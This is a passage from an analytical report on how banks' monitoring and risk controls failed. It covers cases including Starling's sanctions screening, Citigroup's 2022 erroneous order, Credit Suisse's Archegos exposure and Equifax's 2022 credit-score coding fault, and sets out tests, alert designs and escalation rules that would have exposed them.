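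This argument supports excluding particular payments for a stated reason. TD told a regulator that it had always considered ACH payments low-risk, but then could not find any document analysing that risk. Danske's filters excluded customers the bank itself considered high-risk. A bank that wants to exclude a type of payment can write down why, name someone to review the decision each year, and run its ordinary rules over one week of the excluded payments. If investigators read the resulting alerts and find nearly all of them harmless, the bank has evidence for its choice.

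### Checks that expose a gap

The most direct check is to reconcile the monitoring system with its source:

coverage = records that the rules examined / records in the source system

The two numbers must come from separate sources. If the monitoring system supplies both, coverage will always appear to be 100%, because the system can count only what it has received. For a bank's payments, the independent count comes from the ledger that changes customers' balances, and for orders it comes from the exchange's own record. If an exchange recorded a million messages from the bank's clients in a day and the surveillance system holds 8,000, a clerk can find the fault the next morning.

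A bank should calculate coverage separately for each exchange, payment type and customer group, because the overall figure can hide a category with no coverage, as it would have at Danske. It should also measure coverage by both number and value, because the two can differ widely. TD monitored 8% of its transactions by number but 26% by value. The bank needs to check its watch lists in the same way. Counting the names that Starling's software was using would have given 39 instead of 3,088.

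Reconciliation cannot find every fault. Coinbase's transactions reached the system and would have appeared in any count, but the rules failed to match the addresses. Planted test cases can find this kind of fault. At Starling, a tester who picked 20 names at random from the Consolidated List and entered them as customers should have got 20 alerts. Because only 39 names were in use, the tester would have had about a 78% chance of getting none and would have been very unlikely to get more than two. At Coinbase, a tester who typed in neatly formatted addresses might have missed the fault, so it is better for test cases to copy the format of real transaction records, including their oddities.

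Testing trade surveillance needs more care, because a bank that placed spoofing orders on a live exchange would itself be manipulating the market. It can instead check that a genuine order appears in the surveillance system, and replay an old spoofing case in a test copy of the software to see whether the rule flags it.

A floor on alert volume takes less work, since the bank already has the figures. If a rule normally raises 150 alerts a week, someone should investigate when it raises 50. Coinbase would have needed a separate floor for each rule, and JPMorgan one for each exchange. This check can fail because banks usually take the normal level from their own history. Starling's fault dated from 2017, so a floor based on its past volumes would have been far too low. A new system has no history. In both situations the bank can estimate the right level by running the full list over a sample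 of customers, with the settings checked by hand.

The table sets out which of these checks would probably have exposed each fault.

| Firm | Reconciliation | Planted cases | Alert floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | Yes, by counting the names in use | Yes | Yes, once alerts stopped |
| Danske Ireland | Yes, by counting after the filters | Yes, in the excluded categories | Only with a floor for each customer group |
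| Coinbase Europe | No | Yes, with realistic address formats | Perhaps, with a floor for each rule |
| JPMorgan | Yes | Yes, with orders from each exchange | Only with a floor for each exchange |
| TD Bank, ACH payments | Yes | Yes | Only with a floor for each payment type |
| TD Bank, Zelle | No, once TD had added it to the rules | Yes, with payments of a typical size | Yes, with a floor based on Zelle's volume |

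Planted cases do best in the table, but a tester who did not know that Danske excluded stockbrokers from monitoring might never have created a test stockbroker. Reconciliation depends less on testers thinking of every category, because the ones they overlook still appear in the ledger.

Banks also have to repeat these checks after changes, including changes outside the software. Danske's filters stayed the same in 2010, but a new law made them unacceptable. TD's wire rules were no worse after the bank launched Zelle, but they did not cover the new product. The OCC's *Consent Order* against JPMorgan addressed this by requiring a complete inventory of trading venues, automated reconciliation, a version-controlled record of how each venue's data should reach the system, and an assessment of how a change in one system affects the others. JPMorgan also had to get the OCC's agreement before connecting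 to any new venue.

Starling's experience is some evidence that frequent testing works. In September 2021 the bank agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers, but it set up no formal programme to check its compliance and opened more than 54,000 such accounts. In January 2023 its staff began testing every day, and by the end of May they had automated the checks. The number of forbidden accounts then fell sharply, though it did not reach zero for a month until April 2024.

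## Why were warnings that did sound not acted on?

Citigroup and Credit Suisse both detected the danger before they lost any money, whereas Starling's filter raised no alerts on individual customers for seven months. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London received 711 warnings about one order and overrode all those that could be overridden. Credit Suisse staff knew for almost a year that a client was far over its risk limits before the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

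### Fourteen minutes at Citigroup

A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the bank's resulting risk. The times below come from the final notices that the FCA and the PRA published in May 2024.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that watches the bank's own algorithmic orders is on leave and hands over to another desk |
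| 08:54 | The trader starts entering the order and types 58 million into the box for units of the index, not the box for dollars |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, and the trader overrides them and approves a final confirmation |
| 08:56:40 | An algorithm starts selling, and within six seconds the covering desk has 284 alerts about large orders |
| About 09:01 | An index of European shares is down just over 4% from its previous close |
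| 09:07 | The trader checks the bank's positions and sees a rapidly growing bet against European shares |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk, and gets no reply |
| About 13:30 | The second team follows up |

One unit of the index cost about $7,700, so the order was worth $444 billion. The trader checked the order's size, but a price feed had failed and the software had used −1 as the price. As a result, the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, which seemed right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

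The pop-up mixed soft blocks, which the trader could override, with hard blocks, which cancelled the order whatever the trader did. Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks, and they cancelled 58 of the 349 share orders in the basket, worth $248 billion. The trader overrode the soft blocks with one click. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, which the software did not require.

Later controls rejected seven more orders and suspended 242 that had already begun to trade. The algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the whole day. By 09:10:30 it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken basket. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

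### Warnings that cost nothing to dismiss

The most useful warning should have come from the $100 million soft limit on the value of a whole basket, since this order was more than 4,000 times that size. But the software had no price to use in calculating the total, so it only displayed a message at the bottom of the list that it could not find the figure. A safer design would have held the order until someone supplied a price, much as the Basel Committee counts a day with missing data as a VaR exception.

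Traders had also learned to expect pop-ups that didn't matter. In November 2020 a trader on Citigroup's Delta One desk, where the 2022 error happened, dismissed a price warning caused by a real software fault. The trader explained that such pop-ups often appeared because of data problems.

Nobody at Citigroup asked traders to justify overriding a soft limit. In August 2020 the firm's internal auditors reported that managers in the region were not checking whether overrides in this order system were appropriate, and that mistaken orders might disrupt the market as a result. The PRA found that by May 2022 the firm had fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors had identified, but that month a trader could still dismiss 646 soft warnings at once.

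The FCA criticised the pop-up's design, and a shorter list would have been better. But the trader also clicked "OK" on the final confirmation box, which was short and gave a total of about $196 billion. People who dismiss warnings from habit can also dismiss a clear one. Citigroup could have made the trader retype the total, or sent any override above a certain size to a second person.

The covering desk usually watched orders from outside clients, and was filling in for a desk that had been one person short for a year. Its screen linked all 284 alerts to one trader, so a phone call could have ended the selling within a minute or two. But its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and were calling other desks and checking the news to find out who was causing the fall. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. Filters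 like this can spare staff from too many messages, but here the filter hid the large number of alerts that showed something was wrong.

On 1 August 2012, before the stock market opened, systems at Knight Capital, an American securities firm, sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to an error in its order-routing software. The SEC found in its 2013 order that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and that staff generally did not review them. After the market opened, old code on one of eight servers sent out millions of unwanted orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. Knight might have avoided the loss if it had made one person responsible for reading the emails and keeping the router off until someone had explained the error.

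### Eleven months over the limit at Credit Suisse

Staff at Credit Suisse had much more time. Archegos Capital Management invested the private fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos when chosen shares rose and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. The main risk to the bank was that the shares would fall sharply and Archegos would be unable to pay, so the bank held a deposit from Archegos, called margin.

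Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes how the margin protecting the bank shrank. The law firm Paul, Weiss prepared the report for a committee of the bank's directors, using more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents. In 2019 the bank cut the margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The dollar amount was fixed when each swap began, so it did not rise with the share price. On a swap covering $100 million of shares, Archegos would deposit $7.5 million. If the shares doubled in value, the bank would owe Archegos the gain but still hold only $7.5 million against $200 million of shares, or 3.75%.

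The bank set limits on two measures of its exposure to Archegos. Potential exposure was the most the bank should lose, with 95% confidence, if Archegos defaulted. Scenario exposure was what it would lose beyond the margin if markets fell by a set amount.

| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | Potential exposure | $203 million | $20 million |
| 22 July 2020 | Scenario, severe crash | $828 million | $250 million |
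| 24 August 2020 | Potential exposure | $528 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Scenario, "Bad Week" | almost $500 million | $250 million |
| 4 February 2021 | Scenario, "Bad Week" | $595 million | $250 million |
| 17 February 2021 | Potential exposure | $550 million | $50 million |

In late August the head of the risk team inside the trading business asked to replace the severe scenario, in which shares fell by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones, with "Bad Week", in which they fell by 20% and 30%. He argued that Archegos held large companies' shares, which were easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The independent credit-risk department agreed, and the bank switched scenarios in September, although no change in the portfolio had prompted it. Archegos remained over the limit even under the milder scenario.

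In early 2021 the credit-risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating, but in the same review it raised the limit on potential exposure from $20 million to $50 million and the limit on scenario exposure from $250 million to $500 million. The bank's guideline for clients with the new rating was $10 million of potential exposure. As with JPMorgan's VaR model in 2012, staff worked to end the limit breach, which was easier than reducing the risk.

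### Was it reasonable to distrust the figures?

Staff had good reasons to doubt the measure of potential exposure. The bank had changed how it calculated the measure in January 2020, and some of the large new figures came from data errors. The measure could also be far too low. On 5 March 2021, three weeks before the default, the bank's potential exposure to Archegos was about $220,000 by this measure.

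But the doubts justified checking the figures, which the bank could do quickly. When the measure jumped to $721 million on 27 January 2021, credit-risk staff asked for an explanation, and by 2 February specialists had confirmed that the figure was valid. During 2020, staff had largely set the measure aside and relied on scenario exposure. Scenario exposure was also over its limit, so distrust of the first measure was a poor reason to wait.

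Scenario exposure also had a flaw, which made the bank's attempted fixes look better than they were. The bank encouraged Archegos to balance its holdings with bets against the whole market. Suppose a client bets $1 billion that one company's shares will rise and another $1 billion that the market will fall. If all shares fall by 20%, the two bets cancel out and the scenario shows no loss. But if only that company's shares fall, by 30%, the client loses $300 million. Archegos had bet heavily on a few companies, and the shares of several of them fell steeply in the week of 22 March 2021.

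### A committee without a deadline

After losing $214 million on another fund in March 2020, Credit Suisse created a committee to catch this sort of problem. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020. Credit-risk staff were to report any changes and bring Archegos back for discussion "at a future meeting", with no date set. The committee did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021.

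The delay was normal for the bank. In October 2020 its internal auditors found 180 limit breaches, caused by new trading or changes in collateral, that had been open for an average of 47 days. Another 824, caused by market movements, had been open for an average of 100 days. The auditors blamed the delays partly on the lack of set timelines. The investment bank's chief risk officer had to approve any scenario breach above $125 million, and the group's chief credit officer any above $1 billion, but their approval did not oblige anyone to reduce the exposure.

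Seeing Archegos's name often did not help either. It appeared 45 times in the papers of four risk committees in 2020 and 2021, usually on a slide crowded with other clients, but the minutes of only eight meetings mention it. The figures were four to six weeks old by the time the committees saw them.

Nobody was clearly responsible for the problem. Each of the two co-heads of the business that served hedge funds told investigators that the American swaps business was not his responsibility. Traders left credit risk to the risk team inside the business. The head of that team had previously been Archegos's sales contact. In September 2020, a credit analyst complained to his supervisor that the team no longer had people willing to stand up to salespeople. The supervisor agreed, but they could not make the business act.

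In February 2021 the credit-risk department wanted another $1 billion of margin from Archegos. The head of the business's risk team replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos eventually agreed to $500 million, mostly by relabelling money it already had at the bank. The bank's software team had calculated that extending the margin rules for Archegos's ordinary share purchases to its swaps would require another $3 billion. The head of the risk team instead had an analyst draft less strict terms, which required about $1.3 billion. Archegos did not agree to them, and between 11 and 19 March the bank paid it $2.4 billion of gains on its swaps. The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, and its eventual loss was more than 300 times that amount.

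The amount that earlier action would have saved is less certain. Archegos told Credit Suisse that its other banks already adjusted its margin as its positions changed, yet Nomura, one of those banks, lost about $2.9 billion. An analyst warned in February that if all the banks raised margins together, they might force Archegos to sell everything. Credit Suisse's investigators declined to estimate what a different course would have saved. But a forced sale in September 2020 would have involved $9.5 billion of positions at the bank, compared with about $21 billion by early March.

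The investigators worked for the bank's directors, who had an interest in showing that nobody had told them about the risk. Outside supervisors also judged the bank harshly. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve fined UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, $268.5 million over the case, and the PRA fined Credit Suisse's British companies £87 million. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, found serious and systematic violations of financial market law.

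### Why most alerts are false

Staff can hardly take every warning of a rare event seriously, because an alert's precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, depends heavily on how common the problem is.

Suppose a trading desk sends 100,000 baskets a year and ten contain a serious mistake. A warning appears on nine of those ten and on 2% of the rest, or about 2,000 baskets.

precision = 9 / (9 + 2,000) = 0.45%

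Only about one warning in 220 (0.45%) is real, so a trader who dismisses them all without reading will be right more than 99% of the time. Making the warning more sensitive barely helps, because catching all ten mistakes would raise the share of warnings that are real only to 0.50%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave about 100 false warnings and raise that share to 8.3%.

Combining related warnings also helps. On 2 May 2022, 711 messages made it harder for Citigroup's trader to see a single mistake. The software could have shown one line giving the basket's total value and the number of limits it broke. Citigroup had a similar problem in 2018, when its monitoring screen listed alerts without ranking them by size. Staff worked through them in sequence and missed half of a paired trade until after the market had closed, which cost the bank $2.7 million.

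### When to take the choice away

A hard block works even if nobody reads the warning, but every false alarm stops a legitimate trade. In the example above, assume each delay costs the bank $5,000 because prices move while staff sort it out. Turning the warning into a hard block would stop 2,000 sound baskets a year and cost $10 million. A hard block set at a much higher value might catch only six of the ten mistakes but stop only one sound basket. Its precision would be 6/7, or 86%, and its one false alarm would cost $5,000. The bank could keep the soft warning for the other four mistakes.

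Citigroup's London desk lacked an inexpensive control that its New York desk had had since 2013, a hard block on the total value of a basket. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, about 70 times the order the London trader meant to place and less than a hundredth of the one the trader entered. Citigroup added the block in London on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error.

London did have a hard block of $2 billion on each share order within a basket, but that was too high. The trader had meant to sell an average of about $166,000 of each share, and the 291 orders that got past the hard blocks averaged about $670 million each. The block also cancelled only the orders that exceeded it. Cancelling the whole basket after a single breach would have stopped the error, although one unusual order could then hold up hundreds of sound ones.

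Blocks also need maintenance. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. At 15% it suspended only eight of the trader's orders. In a different Citigroup system, traders could loosen a hard block on order size themselves, which in effect made it a soft one. They changed the limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised it.

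### What an escalation rule needs

Hard blocks suit orders that software can stop instantly. A limit breach like the one at Credit Suisse needs a human decision, and the bank has to make sure someone makes it.

| Part | At Credit Suisse | What the rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | None at first, then the client's former sales contact | A person outside the business who can demand margin or stop trades |
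| Time limit | None in September 2020 | Ten working days, which do not restart if the measure or limit changes |
| Default action | None, so trading continued | No new trades that add risk, then a demand for margin |
| Record of reasons | Scattered across emails and minutes | One file with the reason for each extension, who approved it, and results under the old and new measures |

The default action matters most because it changes what happens when people do nothing. At Credit Suisse, delay allowed Archegos to keep trading. Under this rule, anyone who wanted that trading to continue would have had to persuade the owner and put the reasons in writing.

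Archegos had $604 million of scenario exposure on 15 July 2020, against its limit of $250 million. Under a two-step rule for clients over their limits, the bank would have stopped accepting trades that increased the risk after ten working days, on 29 July. That alone would not have been enough, since much of the later growth in exposure came from rising share prices. The second step would have been to demand more margin, which the bank's contract already allowed it to do at no more than three days' notice. Staff regarded that right as a "nuclear" option and never used it. Clients would have had less reason to feel insulted by a margin demand if the bank had routinely made one to every client over a limit.

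A bank can also set a deadline for staff who distrust a measure. They might get five working days to show that a figure is wrong, while the breached limit stays in force. If they succeed, the bank corrects the figure and closes the breach.

A bank with 1,004 open breaches cannot send them all to its chief executive, because the important ones would be missed among the rest, as they were in Citigroup's pop-up. Analysts can close small breaches themselves, and only those that are large or past their deadline need to go higher. Enforcing the default action strictly will sometimes drive away a good client or force a sale at a bad price, so the owner needs the power to grant an extension. Each extension should have an end date, and a second should need approval from someone more senior.

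After Archegos defaulted, Credit Suisse adopted strict time limits for breaches. It also switched 195 clients in a 90-day period to margin that adjusts automatically as their positions change, having switched only four before the default.

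## What could banks see of the models they bought?

When Credit Suisse's exposure figure for Archegos jumped in January 2021, the bank's specialists checked the calculation and confirmed it within a week. Banks often can't check a vendor model this way, because they buy or rent it from another firm that may keep the code, data and method secret. Vendors usually do this so that competitors can't copy them. A seller of fraud-detection software has another reason, since criminals who learned its rules could use them to avoid detection. Some vendors also change a model without telling their customers.

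In their 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the two other US agencies accept that a bank may never receive this material, but they don't lower their expectations much. The bank should still understand how the vendor designed the model and what data went into it. It should compare the model's results with real outcomes and keep checking that the model suits the bank's purpose. If the vendor has customised the model, the bank should document and justify the adjustments.

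A bank can't easily assess a design it can't see. The agencies suggest that for some models, comparing the results with another model's may be more practical than examining the theory. They also allow an outside party to do the validation. A vendor might let an independent reviewer read its code under a confidentiality agreement and give the bank only the conclusions, but the bank would have to trust a reviewer whom the vendor may have chosen and paid.

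The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for large banks, but smaller ones probably depend more on vendors, because they can't afford to build many models themselves.

### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

Equifax is one of three large American credit bureaus, which collect records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders. It turns each person's record into attributes, such as the age of their oldest account, and runs scoring formulas such as FICO's on them. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a server that did this work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law, attributes the resulting fault to "test code" that Equifax had put into the live system (*Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, 2025).

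The new code calculated some attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. Suppose a woman opened her first credit card on 1 April 2012 and applied for a mortgage on 1 April 2022. If the server's date was fixed at 1 April 2021, it would treat the card as nine years old instead of ten, and a formula that rewards long credit histories might give her a lower score.

| 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
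| 17 March | Equifax introduces the faulty code |
| 22 March | Equifax starts investigating |
| 8 April | The fault ends, according to the CFPB |
| About 20 May | Equifax starts telling lenders |
| 1 June | Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, sends them a notice about the fault |
| 2 August | The Wall Street Journal reports the fault, and Equifax publishes a statement |

According to Equifax's own analysis, reported in the CFPB's consent order of January 2025, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, and for 139,000 of them the error was 25 points or more. A lender with a cut-off of 640 would have rejected an applicant whose score fell from 655 to 630. Other people received scores that were too high. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), citing an anonymous industry source, Equifax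 told resellers that about 12% of mortgage scores from the server had changed and that fewer than 1% had moved by more than 20 points.

Equifax seems to have noticed the problem fairly quickly. Newsday, citing the company's later settlement with New York State, reports that the investigation began five days after the code change. On its consumer page *Credit Scores*, Equifax writes that it "found and fixed" the fault, and dates the repair to 6 April. It is less clear what first alerted the company. New York made Equifax promise to check customers' incident reports at least once a week, which suggests that a lender may have complained before Equifax understood what was wrong.

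Lenders had to wait much longer. National Mortgage Professional's source said the first notices came about a week before 27 May, roughly two months after the investigation began and six weeks after the repair. The New York attorney general's account, carried in Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*, dates the notification to the summer. The dates may differ because some lenders and insurers heard later than others. By then many of the borrowers had probably already signed their loans. PYMNTS reported that the lenders included JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally Financial, so size and expertise gave little protection.

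Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022) reminded lenders that they had to correct wrong credit data, whether they had bought it from Equifax or through a reseller. Three weeks later, Fannie Mae decided that the errors in the underlying data were not material under its rules, according to Orrick's *Fannie and Freddie release updated guidance on credit score coding glitch* (2022). This was defensible for a typical mortgage, since most scores had moved by only a few points or not at all, but it did not help people whom a lender had turned down.

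The first remedies also favoured people who had got a loan. Equifax was prepared to supply a new credit report to a lender that had completed a loan and still owned it. It later offered to reimburse lenders that lowered a borrower's interest rate, and National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that dozens of lenders and insurers corrected their customers' prices and claimed the cost. Rejected applicants had no interest rate to correct, so a lender could help them only if it had kept every score it used, including those behind its rejections, and then rescored the applicants.

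### Does the order against Equifax still stand?

The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million on 17 January 2025. Most of the order concerns how Equifax handled consumers' complaints about errors in their files, so the fine was not for the coding fault alone. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order requires a review, including by an internal board, before Equifax makes any change it can reasonably expect to materially affect consumers' files or reports. Equifax must also monitor the results of its changes. If Equifax met the order's deadline for testing its new complaint forms, the order should run until about January 2031.

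The CFPB's order against Equifax appears to be still in force. In mid-2026 the agency's page on the case carried no notice of termination, whereas the agency had posted a dated notice when it ended an order against TransUnion, another of the three bureaus, in November 2025. But few people may be checking whether Equifax complies. American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion* reported that the agency was not overseeing companies other than banks at the time. The law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) found that the CFPB had largely suspended new rules and enforcement on credit reporting in 2025, a year of record consumer complaints on the subject.

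Private lawyers have since obtained far more money than the regulators did. New York settled for $725,000. *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) reports that Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million to settle a class action covering about 4 million people. That is about $25 each before costs, though people who file claims will receive more if others don't. Equifax denies wrongdoing, and the court has scheduled its final hearing for January 2027.

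### Credit scores with a thousand inputs

Even a bank with full access to a model may not understand it. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published on the same day as the Equifax order, summarizes examinations of lenders' credit-scoring models. Some of the car lenders' models had more than a thousand inputs, many of them facts that lenders don't traditionally use to judge credit. The CFPB didn't name the lenders or say whether they had built or bought the models. It also used the plural even where a finding concerned only one institution, so the summary can't show how common these problems were.

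Examiners found that the car lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs for discrimination before using them. The lenders kept an input if their analysis suggested that it improved accuracy at all, without having to establish by how much. An input that barely improved the predictions could therefore stay in the model even if it closely tracked applicants' race.

Once a model uses a thousand inputs, it is hard to check whether they reveal an applicant's background. Changing one input at a time takes a thousand tests for each applicant. But two harmless-looking inputs, such as a postcode and a type of phone, may reveal someone's background only in combination, and a thousand inputs make 499,500 pairs. It is easier to review inputs before they enter the model, or to compare the results for different groups of applicants.

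Examiners found that credit card lenders' models produced worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. They then used free, publicly available software to search for alternative models. For most of the lenders' models, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well. This is strong evidence that the lenders had not searched hard enough, but the alternatives were only candidates, and the examiners told the lenders to do their own search.

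American lenders must also give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons. The car lenders had not validated the method they used to pick those reasons from a model's score. A lender can test a reason without seeing inside the model. If a letter gives "short credit history" as the reason, staff can lengthen the history in a copy of the application and rerun it. If the score hardly changes, the reason was probably wrong.

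In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over similar failings. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which can penalise a reliable borrower for other students' defaults. A tester could have found that effect without reading any code, by changing only the college and rerunning the application.

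The *Supervisory Highlights* described findings and did not create new rules, and the CFPB has since dropped the document's approach to discrimination. Lawyers at Troutman point out that the agency released it on the last Friday before the change of administration. By spring 2025, according to the CFPB's semi-annual report, the agency had stopped using unequal outcomes as a basis for supervision and was concentrating on intentional discrimination. It had also closed about three-quarters of its supervisory actions and most of its open examinations. Its examiners were still reviewing the lenders' repairs in January, so some of that work may never have been finished. Lenders still have a legal duty to give accurate reasons for their credit decisions.

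### What a buyer can test without the code

The simplest test is to have the vendor's model score the same made-up applicants every morning. The bank works out the correct scores when it accepts the model, then investigates any unexplained change. If the vendor is a credit bureau, the bank needs its help to run the test, because the scores come from files that the bureau holds.

If a fault changes 12% of scores, as at Equifax, a single randomly chosen case has an 88% chance of missing it. The chance that every one of n independent cases misses it is:

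0.88^n

The chance of missing the fault is 7.8% with 20 cases and 1.0% with 36. A few dozen cases would therefore probably have exposed it on its first morning, provided that staff investigated changes of even a point or two. If staff had ignored changes of 20 points or less, they would have missed the fault about 70% of the time with 36 cases.

The test cases also need correct answers that change over time. Suppose a made-up consumer applied for a credit card on 1 March 2022. The number of credit applications in the past month should be one until the end of March and zero soon afterwards. If a server's date gets stuck on 17 March, the number stays at one. A tester who expects the same result every day will miss the fault.

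Even well-chosen test cases mainly detect changes in a model. They won't reveal a fault that was already there when the bank recorded its expected answers, unless someone can work out the right answers independently. They also can't show whether a changed score is an error or an improvement. And a vendor that recognises the test files could treat them more carefully than real ones.

Watching the scores of real applicants would have been much less effective. In a letter to Equifax, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited a big bank at which 18% of applicants had received wrong scores, by 8 points on average. Even if every error had been in the same direction, the bank's average score would have moved by only 0.18 × 8, or about 1.4 points. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a week and its applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. Its average score would then typically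 change by about 1.4 points from week to week by chance, so the bank could not tell the fault from chance variation. The population stability index would be around 0.0002, far below the usual threshold of 0.1 for a closer look.

The same fault is much easier to see if the bank also buys another bureau's score for each applicant and tracks the gap between the two. Both scores describe the same person, so the gap varies less than the scores do. If the gap has a standard deviation of 30 points, its average typically changes by about 0.4 points from week to week, and a shift of 1.4 points stands out. But the bank would have to pay for two scores, and buying the second for only 1,000 applicants a week would raise the typical weekly change to 1.3 points and hide the fault again.

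The second supplier also has to be independent of the first. Equifax sold its wrong attributes as well as its wrong scores, and other companies may have used those attributes in their own formulas. If a bank had compared an Equifax score with a score from one of those formulas, the two could have agreed because both were wrong.

Equifax was itself a careless buyer. Until February 2023, it generally settled disputes about bankruptcies by asking a vendor that searched public records automatically. The CFPB found that Equifax did not meaningfully audit, monitor or test the vendor's data, although it could have checked the public court records cheaply online. That check would not have required the vendor's code or a second vendor. The order now requires Equifax to check a sample of these disputes every month and audit the vendor every two years.

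Tracking repayments is still necessary, but it is too slow to catch a fault like the one at Equifax. It is better at finding a vendor model that slowly loses accuracy or that never suited the bank's customers. A score built on homeowners across the country may rank homeowners well but do badly for a bank that lends mainly to students.

### What a contract can add

Tests can show a bank that something has changed, but usually only the vendor can explain why. A contract can require the vendor to give notice before any change to the model, let the bank run the old and new versions together for a period, and report suspected faults promptly.

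If Equifax's contracts had required it to notify lenders within two working days of opening an investigation, lenders would have been warned by 24 March, 15 days before the date the CFPB gives for the repair. They could have used another bureau's scores or held back borderline rejections. Vendors can fairly object that many problems they investigate turn out to be harmless, and that customers would soon ignore the notices. A reasonable compromise is to require notice only if the vendor still can't rule out wrong scores after five working days. Lenders would then have known by 29 March.

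The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, found banks trying out similar measures when it reviewed their management of AI models in 2024. Most extended their controls for in-house AI to other firms' products where they could. To make up for what they couldn't see, some were considering extra testing and backup plans in case a vendor's system failed or was withdrawn. They were also considering contract terms on performance, the bank's right to audit the vendor, and notice when a vendor added AI to an existing product. Such notice matters because a routine software update can give a bank an AI model it never decided to buy. The review described these practices but did not measure how well they worked.

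A large bank can probably negotiate such terms. A small lender has little bargaining power against one of only three national bureaus, and SR 26-2 places no duties on the vendor. A right to audit is also of little use to a bank with nobody qualified to carry one out.

### Why one fault reaches many banks

Suppose ten banks each build their own credit model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. If the faults are independent, there is practically no chance that all ten banks will have one in the same year. If the banks all rent the same model from one vendor, and it also has a 1% chance of a fault, they will all be wrong together about once in a hundred years. The average number of banks with a faulty model is 0.1 per year in both cases.

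A shared fault is worse for borrowers. Someone wrongly rejected because of a fault in one bank's own model can apply to another bank, but in March 2022 an applicant with a wrong Equifax score could have received the same answer from several lenders, and the repeated rejections would have seemed to confirm that the first was right. Mortgage applicants had some protection because American lenders commonly obtain scores from all three bureaus and use the middle one. If a borrower's scores are 700, 705 and 712, and Equifax wrongly lowers the 705 to 680, the middle score falls by only five points, to 700.

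Sharing a vendor has advantages too. Equifax fixed the server for all its customers at once, whereas ten banks with ten faulty models would each have had to find and fix their own fault. A specialist vendor may also make fewer mistakes than a small bank that builds its own model, in which case banning shared models would leave borrowers worse off.

SR 26-2 asks banks to consider the combined risk when several of their models rely on the same data or assumptions. A bank can do that for its own models, but it doesn't know how many of its competitors depend on the same server. Supervisors could find out by asking every bank for a list of its vendors. During a fault, the vendor is best placed to see the pattern. One lender with two odd scores may reasonably put them down to chance, but if 50 lenders each report two, someone at the vendor can compare a hundred cases.

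## Which practices caught the failures, and how long did they take?

Equifax took five days to start investigating its faulty credit scores, and then about two months to start warning lenders. Most of the other firms also had two delays, one before anyone noticed the fault and another before anyone with authority dealt with it, and better tests shorten only the first delay.

The table gives both delays for the named firms whose records contain enough dates. "Action" means someone repaired the fault or stopped the activity, so raising a limit doesn't count. The table leaves out the VaR exceptions of March 2020 and the loan models of that year because the surveys don't name the banks. Back-tests revealed the VaR exceptions by the next day.

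| Firm and fault | Fault began | First recorded warning, and who had it | Action | Delay before warning | Delay before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling, sanctions screening | July 2017 | March 2021, the regulator | February 2023 | 3 years 8 months | 23 months |
| Danske Ireland, excluded customers | 2006 | May 2015, internal auditors | March 2019 | About 9 years | 3 years 10 months |
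| Coinbase Europe, address matching | October 2020 | 2021 for one error, the American sister company; April 2022 for two, an outside firm | Two to three weeks after each discovery | 10 months for one error, over 17 for two | Two to three weeks |
| JPMorgan, trade surveillance | 2014 or earlier | June 2021, staff connecting a new exchange | 2021, at the worst-affected exchange | About 7 years or more | Up to 6 months |
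| TD Bank, unmonitored payments | About 2011 | 2017 or earlier, staff | Not before April 2024 | Up to 6 years | Over 6 years |
| JPMorgan, London Whale | January 2012 | 16 January 2012, risk staff (VaR limit) | 23 March 2012, trading stopped | None | Nearly 10 weeks |
| Silicon Valley Bank, interest-rate risk | 2017 | 2017, the bank (its own limit) | None before it failed in March 2023 | None | Over 5 years |
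| Two Sigma, open access to models | March 2019 or earlier | March 2019 or earlier, staff | August 2023 | Unknown | At least 4 years 5 months |
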